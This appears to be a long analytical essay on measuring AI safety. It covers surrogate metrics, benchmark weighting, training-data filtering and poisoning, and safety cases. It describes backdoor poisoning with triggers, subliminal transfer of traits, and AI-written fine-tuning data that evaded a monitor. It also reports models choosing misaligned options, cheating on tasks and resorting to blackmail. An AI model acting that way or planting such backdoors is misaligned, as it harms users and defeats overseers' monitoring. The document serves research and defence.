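In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, and doctors hoped this would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Of 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide, 63 died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a 3.6-fold increase in deaths from abnormal heart rhythm. It also warns that doctors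 later applied the result to patients quite unlike those in the trial.

In the same year that the trial stopped these two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Researchers usually turn it into four criteria:

- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
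- Once one accounts for the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the outcome.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet, because the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. For an AI system, the treatment is a change to the system, the surrogate is the number of harmful inputs that reach the model, and the outcome is harm. A new filter could roughly meet the criterion if it blocks equal proportions of dangerous and weak inputs. Retraining the model could not, because it changes susceptibility but not exposure. Connecting an assistant to a bank account could not meet the criterion either.

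Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give three reasons why improving a surrogate does not reliably improve the outcome, even when the surrogate predicts the outcome in individual patients. All three have close parallels in AI.

The treatment may affect the outcome directly, as the heart drugs presumably did. Similarly, a company might install a filter and train its model to refuse less in the same update.

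A third factor, such as safety spending, may affect both measures. Companies that spend heavily may have both good filters and robust models. Low exposure would then correlate with low harm across the industry, even if the models' robustness prevented most of the harm.

People may also react to the surrogate. Doctors who see that a tumour has not disappeared may treat the patient more aggressively, which can cancel the difference between two drugs. A company that sees its exposure fall may let its agent make larger payments, which makes the attacks that still succeed more severe.

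Buyse and colleagues therefore want evidence from many trials that treatments which improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients, those whose tumours disappeared before surgery were far less likely to relapse or die. Yet the treatments' effects on tumours explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse and death (an *R*² of 0.03). In another group of breast cancer trials, a different surrogate, survival without a relapse, had an *R*² of 0.85 for overall survival. A good surrogate can also become less predictive over time. In advanced bowel cancer, a measure of how long tumours stay under control had an *R*² of 0.98 in older trials and 0.46 in newer ones, possibly because patients now have more effective later treatments.

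*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this theory to companies that want to release changes to AI products based on test scores, without an experiment on real users. Each past change takes the place of a clinical trial, and the company compares its effect on the score with its effect on users. The changes have to be similar. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which the score predicts nothing within each group, but pooling them gives an *R*² of 0.81. Pooling filter upgrades with model replacements could easily produce the same mistake.

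Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 experiments with news headlines. A language model rated how informative each headline was, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. The *R*² was 0.023. The rule would allow a new headline to be released without an experiment only if its score rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline needed an experiment. Informativeness is a poor surrogate for clicks, since informative headlines may not attract them, but the example shows that a precisely measured surrogate can still be invalid.

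A company that wanted to rely on exposure counts would need a similar record of how much exposure and harmful outputs changed with each of many past filter updates. It would also have to keep checking the relationship between the two, because once it releases updates based on exposure alone, it stops collecting the outcomes that would show if the relationship stopped holding. Schultzberg proposes measuring outcomes for a random sample of those updates.

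Without such a record, exposure is a reasonable substitute for outcome when comparing one system with itself over a short period, if the model, its tools and the kinds of attack stay the same. Exposure also sets an upper limit on how many inputs can cause harm. If only three harmful inputs reach a model, at most three can make it misbehave, however susceptible it is. However, each of the three might cause many harmful actions, and exposure does not limit how severe those actions are.

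### "Fewer harmful inputs reach the model, so it is safer"

This argument also assumes that the count really fell, but a classifier that has become worse at recognising harmful inputs would flag fewer of them too. Even if the count did fall, the reason matters. If attackers lose interest, *N* and harm both fall, but the system is as easy to attack as before and the attackers may come back.

Lowering exposure reduces harm only if the inputs that no longer reach the model would have caused harm. Yang's study includes a case where this condition fails. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the three judges together already caught all of the newly caught cases, so adding the rules to a system with those judges stopped no additional harmful actions. Similarly, a filter that blocks only what the model would have refused lowers exposure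 without reducing harm.

A lower reach rate reduces expected harm only if susceptibility (the chance that harmful behaviour takes effect) and severity do not together rise enough to cancel the gain. If system A's reach rate fell from 3% to 1% but a new payment tool made each harmful output do ten times as much damage, expected harm would more than triple.

Finally, "it" can mean the whole system or only the model inside. A filter can make the system safer without changing the model. If another company uses A's model without the filter, 10,000 attempts produce 7,000 harmful outputs. Anyone judging the whole system should also count the honest requests the filter blocks, since a person in distress who asks about suicide and gets no answer may be worse off.

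The argument works best when a company upgrades the filter on an otherwise unchanged product and a test shows that harmful outputs also fell. It does not work for comparing companies, because it includes nothing about the second company's model.

### Weighting test scores by real-world prevalence

Test scores have the opposite gap because they measure susceptibility but not exposure. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% report mainly the share of tests that a model passes or fails. They propose multiplying each category's failure rate by its *prevalence*, the share of real queries that belong to that category. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, their refusal rates and prevalences give the following results.

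| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful requests answered per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The paper prints about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which do not follow from its formula. The model refuses at least four in five requests in every category, but it answers about 800 times as many requests for sexual content as for self-harm. Most of that gap comes from prevalence, since requests for sexual content are about 120 times as common, while the model's failure rate on them is seven times as high. The prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges between people and chatbots, and the people in it may not be typical users. The calculation also assumes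 that a model refuses real requests as often as test prompts in the same category.

Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. After weighting by estimated use, severity and how far the responses fell short, they estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's. But they estimated that teenagers have 20 times as many of these conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol (46,200 a month against 2,300), so its potential harm per conversation is lower. They stress that neither figure is a count of teenagers who came to harm.

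The method is weakest at accounting for severity. In a table of answered requests, sexual content looks like a far bigger problem than self-harm, although one bad answer to a suicidal person may do more damage than thousands of explicit stories. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a justification for the distinction. Yu and colleagues point out that harm need not be proportional to the number of failures, since twice as many answers to extremists could do more than twice the damage.

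Severity is hard to estimate, even in money. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users roughly $10,000 a year. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by a prevalence of about 1%, a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. They present this as an illustration, and most of the inputs are rough. The typical award is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of a range from $345 to $2.9 million. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which is higher because of a few very large awards. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the estimate rises to well over $100,000 a year without any change in the model, its exposure or its failure rate.

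## Harmful training data as a form of exposure

A model is also exposed to harmful text during training, before anyone uses it. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next word in a dataset of billions of words, mostly from the web. In *fine-tuning*, it learns how to behave, for instance as a helpful assistant, from a much smaller set of examples. Either dataset can contain hate speech, instructions for crimes, or examples that an attacker planted.

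Developers often judge training data by how much harmful material it contains, which is an exposure metric. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "data safety report card" for every published dataset. The card shows how the texts score on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 5, and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens (words or parts of words). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining as part of a model's safety work.

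The formula that multiplies attempts, reach rate and susceptibility does not apply to training, because no later answer comes from a single training text. To find out whether reducing the amount of harmful data makes a model safer, researchers have to train similar models on different data and compare them.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to create a model that lacked the biology someone might use to build a weapon. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with documents on the subject and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

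The filter first looks for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. The strictest version drops the rest, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, sends documents with two or more terms to a small classifier, which keeps the harmless ones. The filtering takes less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

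O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Models can easily beat chance on such multiple-choice tests without knowing the biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, while random guessing gets 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

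The filtered models were also hard to retrain. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, and earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models still substantially resisted learning the missing biology after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about it. That attack took only 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time, since the dataset they used and its tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

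*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as the unwanted subject. It estimates that a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the filtered data would need 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same skill at predicting medical text. The effect grew with model size. This is encouraging because both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the trend could change beyond 1.8 billion parameters.

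### Removing toxic and unsafe text

Filtering is less reliable when the aim is to change how a model behaves. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of the training data and gave them all the same safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and counted how many harmful requests each model answered.

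| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the texts with the safest score | 43.8% |
| The safest texts, plus less safe texts rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The full recipe, which also puts warning tags in harmful passages | 8.4% |

A developer who relied only on the harmfulness scores would have chosen the second row, which has the worst result. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The safest texts are also a smaller and less varied collection, which may explain some of the five-point rise. The later rows improve because of what the researchers added, which a count of harmful material would not include.

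In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The toxic data made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100, with and without treatments meant to reduce it. In one treatment, *steering*, researchers find the internal activity associated with toxic text and push the model away from it as it writes.

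| Treatment | Toxicity with clean data only | Toxicity with 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, the model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the one trained on clean data, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Li and colleagues think this is because a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing it disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, the model forms a more distinct representation, which is easier to suppress.

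The 2.6 in the last row overstates the method's benefit, because strong steering made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. A fairer comparison is between weak steering of the model trained with toxic data, which gave a toxicity score of 16.3, and medium steering of the clean model, which gave 28.3 and did slightly more damage to general ability. On a second set of prompts, the scores were almost equal, at 20.1 and 20.4, so the size of the advantage depends on the test.

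The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% toxic data and then shrank, though even with more toxic data the steered models were less toxic than the clean one. Li and colleagues do not expect 10% to be the best proportion for other models. They also tried attacks designed to defeat safety training. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and on 38.5% against the model trained with toxic data, a difference that could be due to chance.

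In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied text about AI, from films with evil robots to research papers on deceptive models. They worried that a model might learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios with two options, one of which was *misaligned*, meaning it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes.

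The model trained on ordinary web data chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the data cut this to 31%, so exposure did matter. Another model was trained on the unfiltered data plus invented stories and articles about AIs that behave well, which made up about 1% of the total. It chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, although it was trained on just as much negative text about AI as the first model.

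Adding stories about AIs that behave badly had a smaller effect. The rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51%, but it stayed at 40% on questions about situations the stories did not cover. Once every model had gone through the same further training, the model trained on the extra stories chose misaligned options less often than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the same as in Li and colleagues' experiment. These results all come from multiple-choice answers, and a model that picks the right option may still act differently when it has real tools.

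### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Training data can include toxic posts that were already on the web. An attacker can also *poison* the data by planting examples that teach the model something harmful. The aim is often a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Standard tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

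Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this can be badly misleading. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger and then gibberish. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

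The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The larger models trained on far more clean text, so those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well despite this 22-fold difference. Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

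A metric that counts harmful phrases per million tokens would therefore improve when a developer doubles the clean data, even though the backdoor would work as well as before. A filter's catch rate can mislead in the same way. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter removes 90% of them, the remaining 250 may still be enough to create the backdoor.

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and attackers may need more documents to teach a model complicated behavior. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In another experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

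### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that poisoned training data can have almost no effect until someone adds clean data. Their main experiment relies on *subliminal learning*, in which a "student" model picks up a trait of the "teacher" model that wrote its training data, even though the data are unrelated to the trait.

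The teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German words, in reply to a user called Michael. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a student, another copy of Qwen3-8B, on these lists alone, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered 72% of questions from Michael in German, and none from anyone else.

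Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, raised the rate to at most 4%. When the researchers held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned and was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned. Going from 30% to 100% poisoned would therefore more than triple the exposure but remove the effect.

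Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both the task of continuing a number list and the name Michael, so the data don't show which one goes with German. Training favours whichever explanation needs the smaller change to the student. The task takes up much more of each example than the name, so the student links German to number lists. A normal chat with Michael contains no number lists, so the student answers in English. The clean examples contain number lists without the German trait, which makes the name the better explanation.

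They express this as a ridge regression, a way of fitting a line that penalises large coefficients. If *P* is the number of poisoned examples and *C* the number of clean ones, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *C*)).

Here *q* is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding any amount of unrelated data leaves it at 3%.

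These figures look close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the match is weak support for the idea because the researchers chose the constants to illustrate it. The formula also peaks at about 50% poisoned data when the clean examples match perfectly, and can reproduce the observed 30% only if those examples match less well.

The experiments suggest that the effect depends on several conditions:

- The poisoned examples need a trigger that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed all the names, the German answers disappeared.
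- The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. General instructions in place of the clean number lists produced no German, although in another experiment they had a weak effect.
- There has to be enough poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones.

Large doses of poisoned data can implant a backdoor without any clean data. Gemma 3 4B, an even smaller model, learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone when there were 50,000 or more of them. The formula does not explain this result.

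The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on simple tasks, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. They asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction. When it was trained only on the cheating examples, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, close to the 4.3% before fine-tuning. When honest answers under a normal instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. A small image classifier showed a similar effect. But no one has yet shown this in pretraining or in a large model, and the researchers built all the poisoned datasets themselves.

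Clean data can also weaken a poison. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on subliminal learning without a trigger, in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the effect. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean data made little difference. One therefore cannot predict even the direction of the change from the share of poisoned data without also knowing what the rest of the data contains.

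Larger models show a related problem. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Diluting the bad examples with good ones seems to fix this. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations. On standard questions, both models looked almost perfectly safe even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then asked for the same answers formatted as a Python program.

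| Insecure code in the fine-tuning data | GPT-4o, misaligned answers in code format | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers in code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the code format, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at both doses. After dilution, the misbehaviour appeared mostly when the code format was there to cue it. For GPT-4o, four and a half times as much insecure code raised the rate by less than three percentage points.

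### Data that looks harmless

A filter for German text would let through all the number lists that taught Qwen3-8B to speak German. A filter for misaligned text would have the same problem, since Clarke and colleagues also transmitted misalignment through numbers. In language models, subliminal learning seems to require that teacher and student start from the same model. This limits what an outside attacker can do with it, but developers often train a new model on text written by a closely related one.

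Something similar may happen in commercial models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini after fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers. The traits included confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. For both of these, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. They list seven possible reasons why filtering fails, including subliminal learning and mild examples that filters miss, and say they still don't know which examples carry the traits.

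In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether data could pass a safety screen and still do damage. They asked a Claude model to produce fine-tuning examples that would make a small research model misaligned and also get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test favoured the attacker, because Claude could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. But it shows that a dataset with no flagged examples can be harmful, at least to a small model.

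Plainly harmful examples also differ in how much damage they do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used *training data attribution*, which estimates how much each example contributes to a model's later behaviour. Two selections that each contained 5% of the harmful examples would score the same by count, but training on one led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on the other led to only 20%.

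### Forecasting the effects before training

A more careful reading of the training data might be a better guide than counting. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). This gave them more than 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would make a given failure clearly more common in a given model.

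Leading AI models were bad at answering when they saw only a sample of the data and a description of the model, with AUROC scores from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster in which one AI model inspects the dataset and writes a report, and another rates how coherently and broadly the examples push towards bad behaviour. A simple formula combines those ratings with how common the failure is in general and how prone the model already was to it. The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen, including GPT-4.1.

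The formula's forecasts were useful but far from certain. Their average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting 22%, the share of test cases that turned out badly. The formula relied almost entirely on how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, which is a judgement about the character of the examples. The number of bad examples seems to have mattered less. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of sycophantic answers in one dataset, failures became only slightly more common.

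They also used the forecasts to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset that OpenAI's own filter had passed. On multiple-choice tests, the cleaned data added the least misalignment in all four models, though it tied for least in one. Deleting half the conversations at random should have removed about half of any harmful ones, but it gave the worst result in three of the four models. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the cleaned data again looked best, but the difference from the uncleaned data was within the margin of error. All the datasets had only 1,000 examples and the method covers only fine-tuning, so it is too early to say whether anyone could forecast the effects of a full pretraining run.

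### Knowledge and dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success with biology seemed to contradict the results on toxic text. They ran their own attacks on one of Maini and colleagues' filtered models and found that it did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than an unfiltered one. They suspect the results differ because the filters target different things. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads those documents is unlikely to work it out. A disposition, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

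This is still a hypothesis, but it fits most of the evidence. If a developer has removed nearly every document on a narrow technical subject, the small number left is good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and a test can confirm this. The evidence is strongest for a model that works without outside help. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant biology paper in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented the models from using the abstract in this way, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and access to the text. An agent that can search the web may therefore find what the filter removed, although a person could run the same search.

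A count of harmful training text is weak evidence about a model's dispositions. Tice and colleagues' filter did reduce misaligned choices, so the count has some value, but models with the same amount of harmful text scored 9% and 45%. Backdoors are even harder to assess this way. The number of poisoned documents is more informative than their share of the training data, but a developer would have to be sure of finding almost all of a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions.

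Developers therefore have to test the trained model for dispositions. A company that fine-tunes a model on code should include test prompts in the format of that code, since GPT-4o's misbehaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment was almost undetectable without them. This works only for cues the company can guess. A company inspecting the 105,000 lists of numbers would have had no reason to ask Qwen3-8B a question in the name of Michael and check whether it replied in German.

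## Which metrics a safety case needs

A developer deciding whether to release a model has several kinds of evidence, all incomplete. It can combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for decisions about both developing and releasing AI systems.

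### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

A safety case has one main claim, such as "this assistant will cause less than €50,000 of fraud a year". The writer divides it into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps dividing those until evidence can support each one directly. A case can fail even if all its evidence is sound, because the sub-claims may leave out a way for the harm to happen.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. The last column below adds the measurements that would support each type.

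| Argument | What the developer claims | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm even without safeguards | Tests of what the model can do when it tries |
| Control | It could, but the safeguards prevent it | Reach rate and susceptibility, or a test of the whole system |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it reliably behaves well | Susceptibility, and misbehaviour without an attack |
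| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers' past accuracy |

They expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plans for the same shift in cases about misuse, from inability arguments to control arguments, once a model has a dangerous skill. OpenAI has reached that point in cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Any case for releasing such a model has to depend on its safeguards and its behaviour.

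Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a control argument for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Slightly simplified, it runs:

- The assistant adds less than a threshold *T* to the yearly risk.
  - It could exceed *T* only by helping novices along one known pathway to harm.
  - With the safeguards in place, its help along that pathway adds less than *T*.
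    - The tests do not underestimate the risk over the coming month. (This requires that the test requests resemble real ones, that the testers are at least as able as real novices, and that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.)
    - The estimated risk for the coming month is below *T*.
    - The developer will correct the system within a month of seeing the risk rise towards *T*.
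  - The safeguards will stay in place.

There is no reach rate in this case. A *red team*, people paid to bypass the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. That time reflects the filters and the model together and, unlike a success rate per attempt, it accounts for retries.

An "uplift model" then converts the attackers' time into harm. If novices make *a* serious attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, the yearly risk is

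*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards delay success. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and can use ten a day, and so needs 20 days. If getting round the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days for the same chance of success. If only a tenth as many novices would persist for 60 days as for 20, the safeguards remove most of the added risk. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant from the risk with the safeguarded assistant and compares the remainder with *T*.

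The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the aim is to let developers set thresholds on measured safeguards and base release decisions on them. However, many of the sub-claims rest on expert judgement, which is the only evidence that the test requests resemble real ones and the source of most of the numbers in the uplift model. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy model and warn that its parameters are highly uncertain.

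OpenAI is working towards safety cases for its own models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), also from OpenAI, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life. Sandboxes contain the model during research, alignment tests and close monitoring apply while staff use it, and protections against both misuse and misalignment apply after release. Several of these measures address the risk that the model itself misbehaves, which a safety case covering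 only malicious users would leave out.

A safety case can also merely confirm a decision that managers have already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Clymer and colleagues had suggested that regulators consider both sides, as in a trial, by also reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. A simpler protection is to state what observation would show each premise to be false.

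### A yearly limit, premise by premise

Suppose a company much larger than the one in the email example has a bill-paying assistant and wants to claim that fraud through hidden instructions will cost its customers less than €50,000 a year on average. The claim needs five premises, one for each factor in the formula for expected harm.

| Premise | Figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers make no more than this many attempts a year | 1,000,000 | Filter logs, corrected for false alarms and misses, with room for growth |
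| The filter lets through no more than this share | 2% | A test of the filter on recent attempts that people have labelled |
| The model obeys no more than this share of those | 0.1% | No failures in 3,000 tests on inputs that passed the filter |
| No more than this share of its fraudulent orders causes a loss | 40% | Bank records of stopped and recovered payments |
| The average loss is no more than this | €4,000 | Past losses, or a cap on payments |

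The 0.1% comes from the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 3/3,000 with 95% confidence. The filter lets through 20,000 attempts, so the assistant produces at most about 20 fraudulent orders a year. At most eight of those cause a loss, and the total is at most €32,000.

The first two premises need exposure metrics, the third needs a behaviour metric, and the last two need records of what happened to real payments. Excellent figures for one premise cannot make up for a lack of evidence on another.

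The limit of 20 applies to the yearly average, so a single year can exceed it. If the true average were 20, about one year in twenty would have 28 or more fraudulent orders, even if the attacks were independent.

The 95% confidence applies only to the third premise. If each of the five has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. The company could aim for 99% confidence in each, which would keep the combined chance of error to at most 5%. But at that level, 3,000 clean tests show only that susceptibility is below about 0.15%, so the limit becomes 31 fraudulent orders and about €49,000. That leaves almost no room for uncertainty in the other four figures.

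Severity needs particular care because a few large losses can dominate the average. If 99 losses in 100 are €4,000 and one is €1 million, the average is about €14,000, and eight losses a year total about €112,000. A company that has never seen a €1 million loss might leave it out of its estimate. A cap on payment size, enforced outside the model, would be better evidence than a short history of small losses.

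### What breaks the bound

The easiest mistake is to test the model on the wrong inputs. Suppose the company sends 3,000 randomly chosen attempts directly to the model, including those the filter would block, and sees no failures. Only about 60 of those attempts would have passed the filter, and 60 tests without a failure support a susceptibility of no more than 5%. The limit is then 5% of 20,000, or 1,000 fraudulent orders a year, fifty times as high as before.

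To collect 3,000 inputs that pass a filter with a 2% reach rate, the company has to send about 150,000 attempts through it. It could use a language model to write the attempts, as long as they aren't near-copies of a few attacks. The inputs also have to pass the *current* filter. When the company upgrades its filter, a different set of inputs gets through, so the old tests of the model no longer support the third premise, even if the model hasn't changed.

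A small gap in the tests can matter a great deal. If a share *w* of the inputs that get through belongs to kinds that the tests did not include, the company knows nothing about the model's susceptibility to them and has to allow for the possibility that it obeys them all. The limit becomes

20,000 × [(1 − *w*) × 0.001 + *w*].

With *w* at 1%, this is about 220 instead of 20. The company can lower the figure if it has reason to think the model resists some of the new inputs, but the original 3,000 tests do not provide that reason.

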